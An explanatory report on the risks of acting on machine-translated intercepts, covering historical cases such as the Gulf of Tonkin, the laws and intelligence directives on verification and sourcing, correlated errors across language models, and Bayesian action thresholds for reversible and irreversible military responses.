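The headquarters staff who reviewed the text were working shifts of 12 to 16 hours, and some of the linguists were only a year or two out of language school. The reviewers were unsure whether the message referred to that night. They decided that it did because of when the Americans had intercepted it, a decision Hanyok calls an analytic "coin toss". President Johnson later wrote that experts had told him the phrase could mean either two boats or two men.

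Johnson had approved an air strike before the NSA issued this translation, but he wanted confirmation of the attack. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the military chiefs listed five pieces of evidence that the attack had happened, two of which came from this translation. The next day, American aircraft bombed almost all of North Vietnam's naval installations.

The case is unusually well documented because the NSA kept most of the intercepts, but the Vietnamese original of the decisive message is missing, so nobody can establish which word was translated as "ships". In the NSA's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), Louis Giles, the agency's director of policy, disputed parts of Hanyok's account but acknowledged that it strengthened the argument that there had been no attack. Hanyok defended his article in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006).

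### One warning in time and one too late

Correct decoding can save lives. *Ukraine decodes Russian 'carrots' and 'tea bags' chatter to save lives* (Kullab, 2024) describes a Russian voice on the radio ordering someone to "brew five Chinese tea bags on 38 orange". A Ukrainian soldier known as Mikhass understood this as an order to prepare and fire five Chinese-made artillery shells at a particular Ukrainian position in a forest. He immediately warned the commander there, who had a few minutes to get his men into trenches.

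A person, not a machine, did the decoding in this case. Mikhass had spent months listening to such messages, and his unit also compares what it hears with images. A perfect machine translation would have mentioned only tea, and an operator scanning for talk of artillery would probably have discarded it. Software could still have helped by finding earlier messages about tea bags and showing what had happened after each. The account comes from a reporter who visited Ukrainian units, which have an interest in describing their successes.

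Two Arabic messages from 10 September 2001 illustrate the harm that delayed translation might do. The NSA intercepted phone calls between Afghanistan and Saudi Arabia in which the speakers said that "the match begins tomorrow" and "tomorrow is zero hour". No translator worked on them that day. The agency had rated them "high priority" but not "top priority", according to *US intercepted al-Qa'ida warning on 10 September* (Buncombe, 2002). Translations were ready on 12 September, the day after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington. Officials told CNN (2002) that the translations would have been ready that day even if the attacks had not happened.

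The Joint Inquiry's *Final Report* (2002), by the US Congress's intelligence committees, confirms that the NSA intercepted communications between 8 and 10 September 2001 that suggested possible terrorist activity, but did not translate them until after the attacks of 11 September. According to the report, wider shortages were also to blame. Agencies had backlogs of untranslated material, and their readiness in the languages most important for counterterrorism was only 30%.

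An earlier translation might not have prevented the attacks. CBS News' *9/10 Message* reported that the messages gave no time, place or type of attack, and that intelligence agencies were not sure they referred to 11 September. Nine months later, officials still did not know who the speakers were. At most, an analyst on 10 September could reasonably have sent a general warning, and the government had already received many that summer.

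Still, software can remove this kind of delay. A machine could have translated both sentences within minutes, and even a clumsy version of "tomorrow is zero hour" would have given an analyst reason to call a linguist that day instead of two days later. The analyst would still have had to find it among all the other translations from the same day.

### Why the cases give no error rate

These cases don't show how often machine output misleads the people who act on it. An error becomes public only if someone notices it and someone talks about it. The Palestinian construction worker could tell the police what he had written, but a man killed in an airstrike can't correct a translation of his phone call. The mistake about payments became known because the right officer happened to be present and later spoke to a reporter. If software garbles a warning and an analyst discards it, there may be no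 sign that an error occurred.

Successes also go unreported. Armies keep quiet about intercepts that worked, because the enemy would change its codes or phones if it found out. If a correct translation persuades a commander not to attack a house, journalists have no attack to report.

The useful error rate would be the share of mistranslations among the posts that led to arrests, but nobody has published it. Facebook was translating about 4.5 billion posts a day in 2017, according to Quartz's *Israel arrested a Palestinian after Facebook translated "Good morning" as "Attack them"*. Dividing known errors, such as one wrongful arrest, by all the posts translated gives a tiny but misleading rate, because the police acted on hardly any of those posts.

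One publicly known error is compatible with very different error rates. If an army acts on 1,000 translations, 50 of them are wrong, and 2% of the errors become public, the public hears of one error on average. It also hears of one on average if only five translations are wrong but 20% of the errors become public. The error rate is 5% in the first case and 0.5% in the second.

These cases can't show whether people or machines make more mistakes. Outsiders could examine court records and archives on the two human errors years later, but most of the machine errors are recent and their records are still secret.

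Even a proven mistranslation may not have changed what people did. Johnson had approved his air strike before he had the text about two ships, and the prosecutors in Albany stood by their charges even without the word "commander". In targeting, armies combine AI with so many other kinds of intelligence that it is extremely hard to tell when the AI caused an error, according to the Associated Press's sources.

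The Israeli army's assurance about accuracy would be much more convincing if the army published an error rate from random checks of the translations it had acted on.

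## What do law and intelligence standards require before anyone acts?

The law of armed conflict requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to verify their target, but it does not require an army to publish such a rate. American intelligence agencies have separate rules on how analysts describe their sources. The main texts of both were written before fluent machine translation existed and do not mention it.

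### The duty to verify a target

Most of the relevant law is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not a civilian or a civilian object. If it later becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, they must cancel or suspend the attack, so a language analyst's correction matters legally even after aircraft have taken off.

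Article 50 requires an attacker who is in doubt about whether someone is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52 contains a similar rule for houses, schools and other places that normally have a civilian use. In the Israeli case in which software confused "payment" with the grip of a grenade launcher, a man's status could have depended on one ambiguous word, and there was doubt until somebody worked out which meaning he intended.

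By April 2010, 169 states had agreed to follow the treaty, according to *Protocols Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (2010), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Britain, Russia and Ukraine are parties. The United States signed but never ratified the treaty, and Israel has not signed it. Both must still follow customary law, the rules that states observe because they consider them binding. The ICRC notes that customary rules on the conduct of hostilities exist alongside the treaty and also cover wars against armed groups.

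States disagree, however, about which of the treaty's rules are customary, including the rule on doubt. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, its legal guidance for the armed forces, used to state that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects", as quoted in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023). The manual added that no rule stopped commanders from acting on the information they had in doubtful cases.

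The Pentagon reversed this position in July 2023. Caroline Krass, then its General Counsel, explained the change in Articles of War's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023). The revised manual describes a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. A new section covers feasible precautions to verify targets, with examples. The manual also affirms that commanders may make timely decisions based on good-faith assessments of the information then available.

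Under the revised manual, an American commander who has only a doubtful translation needs information indicating that the target is military; a lack of proof that it is civilian is not enough. Krass's summary does not specify how strong the information must be. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, argues that the revision significantly changes the Pentagon's interpretation of the law but creates confusion about how to implement it.

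### What is feasible when nobody has checked the translation?

When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military ones. It also declared that commanders have to base their decisions on the information reasonably available to them, and that the rule on doubt applies only when substantial doubt remains after they have assessed that information. Lawyers often express this as the reasonable commander standard. They ask whether a reasonable person with the same information and time could have made the same decision, so a mistake that only hindsight reveals does not break the law.

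Suppose a translated call is the main evidence that a house contains fighters, and a language analyst would need five minutes to check the decisive sentence against the recording. If an analyst is on duty and the men are likely to stay in the house for another hour, the commander could hardly call the check infeasible. If the men are about to open fire on his soldiers, five minutes may be too long. Article 57 applies to attacks, and taking cover is not an attack, so if the translation indicates that shells will land on a patrol in two minutes, the patrol can take cover without verifying anything.

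Decisions made weeks earlier also affect what is feasible. A headquarters that plans hundreds of strikes using Arabic intercepts but assigns no Arabic speakers to the work has created its own shortage of linguists. Article 57 applies to those who plan attacks as well as those who order them, so such a headquarters has a weaker excuse than a patrol that unexpectedly picks up a message in an unfamiliar language.

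Machine output can arguably satisfy the duty to verify. The law doesn't prescribe a particular kind of evidence, and when nobody knows the language, a machine translation may be the best information available. Human translators also make mistakes, as the exhausted staff who reviewed the Gulf of Tonkin intercept did. If an army has tested its software on similar calls and found it as accurate as its linguists, a reasonable commander could give both equal weight. Machine output can also protect civilians, for example when a translated call mentions children in the house. A commander who ignores that call because a machine translated it is disregarding available information.

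The opposing argument is that verifying a claim means comparing it with independent evidence. If the suspicion came from a machine translation, rereading the translation or a summary of it doesn't verify anything. An operator who doesn't know Arabic may trust the output in good faith, but a reasonable commander also needs grounds for that trust, and has none if nobody has measured the software's errors on this kind of call.

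The first argument is convincing when the translation is one of several independent pieces of evidence and the unit knows its software's error rate, and the second when the whole case rests on one unchecked sentence and a linguist was available. An army's own rules may also matter. If an Israeli unit skipped the required review by an Arabic speaker before a strike, the rule would be some evidence that the army considered the check feasible.

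These rules do not cover arrests or searches by police in peacetime, which fall under national criminal law.

### How American analysts must describe doubt

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, sets standards for their analysts in *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive does not apply to purely law enforcement information, so it usually does not cover a detective with a translated wiretap.

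The directive requires analysts to identify the sources and methods behind their judgements and to describe factors that affect the sources' quality, such as accuracy, completeness, possible deception and the technical side of collection. It doesn't mention translation, but machine translation can affect accuracy and completeness, so an analyst who relies on it should disclose that.

Analysts also have to state how likely an event is, how confident they are in the basis for that judgement, and what causes the uncertainty. The directive prescribes two sets of terms for expressing likelihood.

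| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

An analyst may not combine a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. This rule is useful for machine translation because a caller's plans may be uncertain even if the translation is perfect. An analyst could write, "A delivery on Friday is likely. We have low confidence in this judgement because it depends on one call that only software has translated." A commander who reads this knows that a language analyst could remove some of the doubt by listening to the call.

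Under the directive, analysts must deliver their work in time for others to act on it, and must not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong. An analyst with an unchecked translation that warns of an attack should therefore pass on the warning and describe its weakness.

Analysts may not follow the scale closely in practice. A writer in The Cipher Brief, who has written and edited thousands of assessments, recalls that only a tiny percentage used the directive's framework. Analysts often write "likely" and "unlikely", but a commander can't assume they have the official percentages in mind.

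A second ODNI directive, number 206 (*Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*), requires analysts to add numbered endnotes that let readers find each source, along with a short description of its quality. Analysts should cite the most original source that is in a form suitable for analysis. For an analyst who reads only English, that source is probably the translation, not the recording, so a reader who follows the endnote may not reach the audio.

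In a crisis, agencies may issue a report without all this information if they reissue it with the sources within 30 days. The reissued report helps historians and inspectors, but a commander may have acted on the first version within an hour. The directive also covers only certain finished assessments. It probably doesn't cover a translated radio message sent straight to a patrol, so the requirements are weakest when the operator has the least time to ask questions.

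Both directives appear to be current. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*, a public list, shows no replacement for either, though the ODNI has amended Directive 203, for example to require annual training. The list also includes a December 2024 supplement to Directive 206. According to Federal News Network, the supplement standardises how agencies cite public and commercial data, including services that use AI, so it appears not to cover intercepted calls.

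### The practice of not reporting from machine translation

Neither directive requires a person to translate an intercept before an analyst reports its contents. That safeguard comes from working practice. Martindale and Carpuat describe a process in which a human translates the material before any further analysis, which should keep machine errors out of reports. Martindale mentions special regulations for this work but does not list them, so agencies may have stricter internal rules.

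Dropping the practice has probably become more tempting since Martindale described it in 2022. The best systems now match professional translators on much public written text, and the volume of material keeps rising. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* reports that NSA software identifies speakers and translates across more than 90 languages, which lets analysts sort through millions of intercepted communications. Even if they forward only a small fraction, the queue for human translation can become very long. Analysts must also produce timely reports, which gives them another reason to skip the queue.

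Agencies have good reason to make exceptions for urgent warnings, such as the two messages from 10 September 2001. An agency could send such a warning immediately, state that only software had translated it, and send a checked translation as soon as possible.

This compromise can fail when a correction comes too late or has little effect, as it did on many listeners to the New Zealand emergency call. It therefore suits warnings that lead to harmless precautions better than reports that could put someone on a target list. Martindale and Carpuat's analysts often misjudged writers' attitudes, which is a strong reason to keep the human check for any report on what a person intends.

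### Rules on AI in late 2026

The ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also known as Directive 505, comes closest to an American labelling rule. It requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. Agencies may omit the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods. Staff remain responsible for decisions based on AI and must be able to challenge, reject or replace its findings when appropriate. Agencies must also keep outputs traceable to inputs as far as practicable, and audit and test their systems.

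The directive's policy provisions don't mention translation, though their definition of AI seems broad enough to include it. A watermark alone would not help an operator much. If software translated every message on his screen, all would carry the same mark, and he still wouldn't know which ones a language analyst had checked.

Directive 505 takes much of its approach to risk from an October 2024 presidential memorandum. In June 2026, President Trump replaced that memorandum and its associated guidance with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). Directive 505 is still on the public list, so its labelling rule seems to remain in force, but it is less clear which risk rules now accompany it.

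The new memorandum's four themes are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises systems that are robust, steerable and controllable, with clear lines of accountability. These aims are sensible, but a robust, controllable translation system can still confuse "who" with "when".

In March 2026, the ODNI was working on a policy framework and standards to speed up the use of AI, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026). In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expected the Pentagon to update its main policy on autonomous weapons soon. That policy would matter most if software passed translated intercepts to a weapon without an operator in between.

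In 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI. They include reliability and traceability, but they are general and don't mention translation.

Intelligence agencies are still working out how to apply such principles. The Cipher Brief's article on AI cites the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, as saying that the agency's analysts are experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite findings from AI. The article lists as an open question what level of confidence should accompany those findings.

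### What should accompany the output

A later reader can judge a translation only if the relevant details stay attached to it. The table shows what a unit could record for the invented Persian call about a visitor.

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Original | Reference number of the recording, and the office that can play it |
| Language | Persian, identified by software |
| Software | Names and versions of the speech recogniser, translator and summariser, and the date they ran |
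| Context given to the software | None |
| Gaps | Two seconds inaudible after the first question |
| Alternative readings | "Who is coming?" or "When is he coming?" |
| Human check | None so far |

Each entry would help with a problem that has occurred in practice or in tests. FBI translators could correct "commander" in the Albany case because they obtained a copy of the original entry, and recording how someone identified the language might have raised the question of Kurdish earlier. A reader should also know which version of the software ran and whether an operator had given it information about what the police suspected. If a person checked the text, the entry should record whether she listened to the recording or read only the transcript, and whether she wrote down what she heard before seeing the machine's version.

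Filling in this record by hand for 10,000 messages a month would be impractical. Software can fill in the first four entries, and a person needs to add the rest only for messages that might lead to action.

Human translators have long marked gaps and doubts. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US Army's academy at West Point, has published an English translation of a notebook from a cache in Iraq. The translation, *Notebook Entries Containing Expense Accounts, Distribution of Payments and Handwritten Notes*, opens with a key to the translator's marks. "U/I-3" in square brackets means three unintelligible words, and "UNK-3" means three words the translator could not find a translation for. The distinction is useful because a better scan might make unintelligible words readable, while a specialist dictionary might supply the missing translations.

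The translator also separates guesses from readings. The translator warns in a comment beside a phone number that one digit may be an opening parenthesis, which could stop an investigator from tracing the wrong person's phone. In another comment, the translator suggests that 129,000 is the sum of five entries, which a reader can confirm by adding them.

The translation doesn't keep to its own system, though. On the third page it correctly marks two unintelligible words. Later it mostly uses "illegible", without the number of words, or just "unknown", often without brackets. One entry records $200 for "Abu unknown" to repair a car. Another lists the expenses of an "unknown group", which could mean that the translator couldn't read the group's name or that the bookkeeper didn't know it. If somebody copied these entries into a database, "Abu unknown" could become a name, and a search could link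 entries about several men as if they were one.

### How a caveat disappears

Doubts can also disappear when people shorten a text. Suppose a language analyst notes that the first question in the Persian call means either "who" or "when", and that nobody has checked the rest of the machine translation. A colleague summarises this as "Second speaker will probably reveal the visitor's identity on Friday." The summary omits the alternative reading and the warning that the translation is unchecked, and keeps only "probably" as a sign of doubt. The commander's briefing slide then reads, "Visitor's identity to be revealed Friday." Each cut was reasonable, but the commander now sees a guess presented as a fact.

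In Martindale's example, the analyst's note about HIGH NOON begins with "I believe". If the next person files the document under "HIGH NOON progress report", the label leaves out that uncertainty and may influence the language analyst who is supposed to check it.

Directive 206 offers some protection because it requires analysts to take the description of a source's quality from the source document, and to note and explain any substantial change. An analyst who cites a report marked "unchecked machine translation" can't remove that mark from the description without saying so. But the rule covers written assessments, and a briefer who presents the main points aloud may not mention the endnotes.

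Stating the doubt in the sentence itself, as in "According to an unchecked machine translation, the visitor will arrive on Friday", is safer than using a footnote because the doubt is harder to drop by accident. Readers will learn to skip the phrase if every line of a report begins with it, so it works best for the few facts on which a decision depends. A unit can test whether its warnings reach the final briefings by tracking 50 marked translations and counting how many still show the doubt there.

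An agency may also remove caveats to protect secrets when it prepares a less secret version of an assessment for wider distribution. Directive 206 allows it to change the information about sources or, if necessary, remove it. Allied soldiers who receive only that version may have to act on a translation without knowing that a machine produced it.

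## When is the evidence good enough to act, and for which action?

In a hypothetical case, a patrol is resting beside a bridge when its commander receives a message in English: "Fire on the bridge at six." Software transcribed and translated it from a radio transmission and flagged it as an attack order, but nobody who knows the language has listened to the recording. The commander can ignore the message, order his soldiers into cover, or ask for an air strike on the farmhouse where the radio is transmitting. How sure he needs to be depends on which action he is considering, because taking cover needlessly for an hour does far less harm than striking a family's home.

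### What one flag is worth

Suppose one in 1,000 messages on this radio network is a real attack order, a share called the *base rate*. Suppose also that the software flags 90% of real orders and 1% of harmless messages.

Out of 100,000 messages, 100 are real orders, and the software flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged messages are real orders, so the message about the bridge has about an 8% chance of being one.

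That is low, but about 80 times as high as before the flag. Bayes' rule gives the same result in odds. The odds before the flag were 1 to 999. The software is 90 times as likely to flag a real order as a harmless message (0.90 / 0.01), so the flag multiplies the odds by 90, which gives 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11.

An operator who knows that the software flags 90% of attack orders may assume that 90% of its flags are correct. Psychologists call this the inverse fallacy. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (Mandel, 2015) gives a medical example. About 1% of women in a screening programme have breast cancer, and the test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 9.6% of those who don't. A woman who tests positive therefore has a nearly 8% chance of having cancer. Of 100 physicians given this problem, 95 gave an answer roughly ten times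 too high.

Mandel taught 43 trainees at Canada's school for military intelligence to solve such problems with counts, as in the 100,000 messages above. The probabilities they gave to two mutually exclusive possibilities, which should add up to 100%, added up to 91% on average before the lesson and 99% after it. The share of trainees who always chose the possibility they had rated as more likely rose from 53% to 83%. This is a good result for a short lesson, but the second test came immediately afterwards. The two possibilities were also equally common in every problem, so the study didn't test whether the trainees would allow for a base rate of one in 1,000. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, found that counts also help when people have to combine several pieces of evidence.

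The base rate depends on the situation. If an offensive has begun and one message in 100 on this network is now an attack order, the same flag means a 48% chance that the order is real. The commander can use the higher rate if he knows about the offensive from other sources. If he believes in the offensive only because of flagged messages like this one, using the higher rate counts the same evidence twice.

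### What a second report adds

Suppose a second system with the same rates also flags the message about the bridge. The table shows what happens to the first system's 90 correct flags and 999 false alarms, depending on how many of the false alarms the second system repeats.

| False alarms repeated | Real orders flagged by both | Harmless messages flagged by both | Chance that the order is real |
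|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| 8% | 81 | 80 | 50% |
| 50% | 81 | 500 | 14% |
| All, because it flags exactly the same messages | 90 | 999 | 8% |

An independent second flag multiplies the odds by 90, as the first one did. If the second system repeats half of the first one's false alarms, its flag multiplies the odds by only 1.8 (0.90 / 0.50). Corroboration means support from a source whose errors are independent of the first's, and even a modest overlap in errors removes much of the second flag's value.

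Tests of large language models suggest that shared errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A unit that buys the two best systems may therefore get less corroboration than it expects.

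Adding more models does not solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but that answer often lost the vote because the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar overlap in forecasting, with an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

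A translation can be wrong in more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so the overlap between models' errors may be smaller. *From Outliers to Errors* had four models translate the same 1,700 passages from Pali. The researchers checked only the translations that differed markedly from the human versions, and found major errors in 150 passages. Only one model made a major error in 132 of these passages, two did in 17, and three did in one. These counts imply that when one model made a major error, each of the others also made one in the same passage about 8% of the time, on average. If the errors were independent, the rate would have been about 2.5%. The true overlap could be larger, because the remaining translations weren't checked. In the bridge example, an overlap of 8% lowers the probability from 89% to 50%.

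Two systems can also share a component. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) compared Ultravox, which takes audio directly, with a speech recogniser that passes a transcript to a language model. Both systems used Llama 3.1 as their language model, and both had to sort spoken news items into four subjects. When both were wrong, they chose the same wrong subject 96% of the time. In 81% of these cases the transcript was correct, so the shared language model had caused the error. An operator who knew only the product names would have had no reason to suspect that the systems shared a model.

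Agreement between systems is stronger evidence when they could be wrong in many different ways. If static hides a place name, two systems that guess wrongly will probably guess different places, so a match is good evidence that both are right. If a word has only one plausible wrong reading, as with "who" and "when" in the earlier Persian call, two wrong systems will match. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) proves a mathematical version of this. If wrong answers divide equally among three alternatives, an answer with more than a third of the votes must be right. If all the wrong answers are the same, even a unanimous answer could be wrong.

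*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) makes a stronger case for comparing models. It found that agreement between different models could be a better check on reasoning than software trained to judge each step. But on six problems, all four models agreed on an answer marked wrong. Two of these were not real errors, while in the other four the models had made the same assumption. A translation convention, such as always translating an ambiguous word in its military sense, could mislead several systems in the same way.

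### When several reports count as one

Reports can also multiply without any new evidence. Suppose the commander sees the flagged message, then reads about an attack on the bridge in the daily intelligence summary, and then hears of it from a neighbouring unit. If he treats these as three independent flags, he will calculate odds of about 730 to 1, or 99.9%, that the message is a real attack order. But the summary and the neighbouring unit both relied on the same translation and would have repeated it whether it was right or wrong. Their reports therefore leave the chance of a real attack order at 8%.

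Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, virtually all American intelligence on mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Because many reports repeated his claims, the evidence appeared to be growing, a problem known as *circular reporting*.

Software that summarises other software's summaries can make it harder to see that reports share a source. In one experiment in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), AI agents reading the same feed accepted a rumour more than half of the time, even when the experimenters took a majority vote or had another model judge with access to the original material. The paper suggests recording which fragments support each conclusion and which connections an agent added itself. A unit handling intercepts could also count all reports that go back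 to the same recording as one.

Reports from different instruments can also share a cause. According to Hanyok, on the night of 4 August 1964, officers on the destroyer Maddox took a radar contact's turn for a torpedo launch and alerted the sonar operators. Both American ships then swerved, and sonar operators reported more than two dozen torpedoes. They were hearing the ships' own propellers, reflected off the rudders. Radar and sonar seemed to confirm each other, but the ships' turns in response to the radar reading had caused the sonar reports.

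An operator should also consider what other evidence to expect if the message were real. During the real attack of 2 August, American stations intercepted reports tracking the Maddox and orders to the North Vietnamese boats. On the night of 4 August they intercepted nothing of the kind. When another report indicated that crews were preparing to tow two of the suspected boats, the NSA suggested that other boats had attacked. Hanyok calculates that those boats would have had to travel at nearly 70 miles per hour, 58% above their top speed.

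If an attack would usually produce other traffic, finding none is evidence against it, and the operator can weigh that evidence with Bayes' rule. Suppose a real attack on the bridge would produce other intercepted traffic 90% of the time, and that no such traffic appears without an attack. If the operator finds none, he multiplies the odds that the order is real by 0.1. Even with two independent flags, the chance of a real order then falls from 89% to 45%.

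### The action threshold

To decide what to do, the commander has to compare two mistakes. C(false alarm) is the extra harm of acting on a false message, compared with not acting. C(miss) is the extra harm of not acting on a real one, compared with acting. If *p* is the probability that the message is real, acting costs (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm) on average, and not acting costs *p* × C(miss). Acting is better if

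*p* × C(miss) > (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm)

which is the same as

*p* > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

The right-hand side is the *action threshold*. Each cost includes only the losses the patrol would have avoided by making the correct choice in that situation.

Suppose being caught in the open is 50 times as bad as spending a needless hour in cover. The threshold for taking cover is then 1/51, or about 2%. If a wrongful strike is 20 times as bad as a missed one, the threshold for a strike is 20/21, or about 95%. The message about the bridge, at 8%, justifies taking cover but falls far short of justifying a strike. Even two independent flags, at 89%, would not justify one.

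Pauker and Kassirer introduced this method into medicine, where doctors also have to act on uncertain evidence. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain that a patient has lung cancer before giving chemotherapy.

The threshold also depends on who is at risk. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which doctors decided whether to treat imaginary hospital patients with HIV for possible tuberculosis. Their choices implied a threshold of about 3% for unstable patients and 80% for stable ones. Likewise, a warning that should send a patrol into cover may not justify any change at a base with concrete walls. If an attack there would do only 2 units of extra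 harm, the threshold for spending an hour in the shelters is 33%.

People's intuitive thresholds for acting can differ greatly from calculated ones. de Rooij and colleagues found that most doctors would not treat suspected tuberculosis below a probability of 20% to 50%, while calculations from the harms of the disease and the treatment gave about 2% to 3%. One explanation is that doctors consider harm they cause by treating worse than harm they allow by not treating. That preference may be reasonable when the action is a strike, but when the action is taking cover, it could lead a commander to ignore warnings he should heed.

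### When is it worth waiting for a language analyst?

Checking is also an action. It takes the analyst's time, and the situation may get worse while the operator waits. *Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* states that a further test is useful only if its result could move the probability of disease across the threshold for treatment.

Suppose a language analyst confirms 95% of real orders and mistakenly confirms 2% of false ones. Using the formulas that de Rooij and colleagues give for medical tests, her answer can change the decision about a strike only if the probability that the order is real is between about 30% and 99.7% before she checks it. The message about the bridge starts at 8%, and her confirmation would raise it to 81%, which is still too low for a strike. If two independent systems have flagged the message, it starts at 89%, and her answer determines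 whether the evidence is good enough for a strike. The probability rises to 99.7% if she confirms the message and falls to 29% if she rejects it.

For taking cover, the range is about 0.04% to 28%, so her answer matters at 8%. But these ranges ignore delay. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* includes the cost and harm of the test itself, which narrow the range in which testing is worthwhile. The table compares the commander's options if the analyst needs five minutes and, for simplicity, is always right. A real attack has a 10% chance of starting in that time.

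| Plan | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Ignore the message | 4.1 |
| Spend an hour in cover without asking the analyst | 0.92 |
| Wait in the open for her answer | 0.41 |
| Take cover, and leave after five minutes if she finds no order | 0.08 |

Taking cover while she listens is better here than either waiting in the open or spending an hour in cover. Of those two, waiting in the open is better, but an hour in cover would be better if the chance of the attack starting within the five minutes exceeded 22%.

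A strike cannot go ahead provisionally in the same way, so the commander has to compare striking now with waiting. Suppose other evidence has raised the probability to 97%, just above the threshold. A strike now has a 3% chance of being wrongful, so its expected harm is 0.6 (0.03 × 20). Waiting for the analyst risks losing a real target, which counts as a harm of 1. Waiting is still better unless the target's chance of escaping in the meantime exceeds about 62%. Passing the threshold therefore justifies a strike only if waiting to learn more would have a higher expected harm.

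Most targets of the retaliatory strike after the supposed attack in the Gulf of Tonkin were naval installations, which would still have been there a day later. Captain Herrick suggested searching for wreckage from the air in the morning, but by Hanyok's account President Johnson approved the strike within three hours of the end of the shooting. Hanyok notes that Johnson was also in the middle of an election campaign, in which hesitation could have hurt him. Political risk can give a leader a real reason not to wait, but it doesn't make the evidence any better.

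Checking all 1,089 flagged messages at five minutes each would take the analyst about 91 hours, or roughly one hour for each of the 90 real orders, and would expose nearly all the false alarms. Missing an attack would be much worse than spending that time. She should start with the messages that someone is about to act on irreversibly.

### From reversible to irreversible

A strike requires stronger evidence when the patrol can take cover instead. Suppose a real attack would do 55 units of harm to the patrol in the open and 5 in cover, a successful strike would prevent the attack altogether, and a wrongful strike would do 100 units of harm. If the patrol can only strike or stay in the open, a strike is justified when the probability of a real attack is above about 65% (100 / 155). If the soldiers can take cover, a strike prevents only the remaining 5 units of harm, and the threshold rises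 to about 95% (100 / 105). A commander who compares a strike only with doing nothing will therefore strike on too little evidence.

The table ranks the responses to the bridge message roughly by how easily the commander can undo them. The downsides listed are invented. Those of the first two responses are relative to carrying on as before, and those of the rest are relative to staying in cover.

| Response | Harm if the message is false | False alarm cost | Miss cost | Threshold |
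|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect more, for example with a drone | A few minutes of other people's time | 0.1 | 50 | 0.2% |
| Warn the patrol, which takes cover | A lost hour | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Move the patrol elsewhere | An unguarded bridge and a risky drive | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Detain the man with the radio | An innocent man loses his freedom | 15 | 5 | 75% |
| Strike the farmhouse | Innocent people die | 100 | 5 | 95% |

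At 8%, the commander should send the drone and have his soldiers take cover. At 50%, he could also move the patrol. At 89%, he could detain the man if the law allows it, but he still should not strike.

Reversibility is a matter of degree. Soldiers warned to take cover in a ditch can leave it later, but the warning may reveal to the enemy that someone is reading their messages. Police can release a detainee, but he has still lost the six months he spent in prison. Moving a patrol can put it on a mined road. Doing nothing can also be irreversible, because soldiers may die if their commander ignores a correct translation.

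Reversible actions can also allow time to gather more information. With his soldiers in cover, the commander can wait to see whether anything happens at six. He should decide beforehand when they will come out, or a precaution based on one doubtful sentence may last all night.

### Objections to the rule

A rough range for these rates is often enough, which helps because usually nobody in the field knows them. Suppose the commander knows that between one in 10,000 and one in 100 messages are real orders, and that the software flags between 0.5% and 5% of harmless ones. If it catches 90% of real orders, the chance that the bridge message is real is between 0.2% and 65%. A strike is wrong throughout this range, but taking cover is right in most of it, and where it is wrong, the patrol loses an hour.

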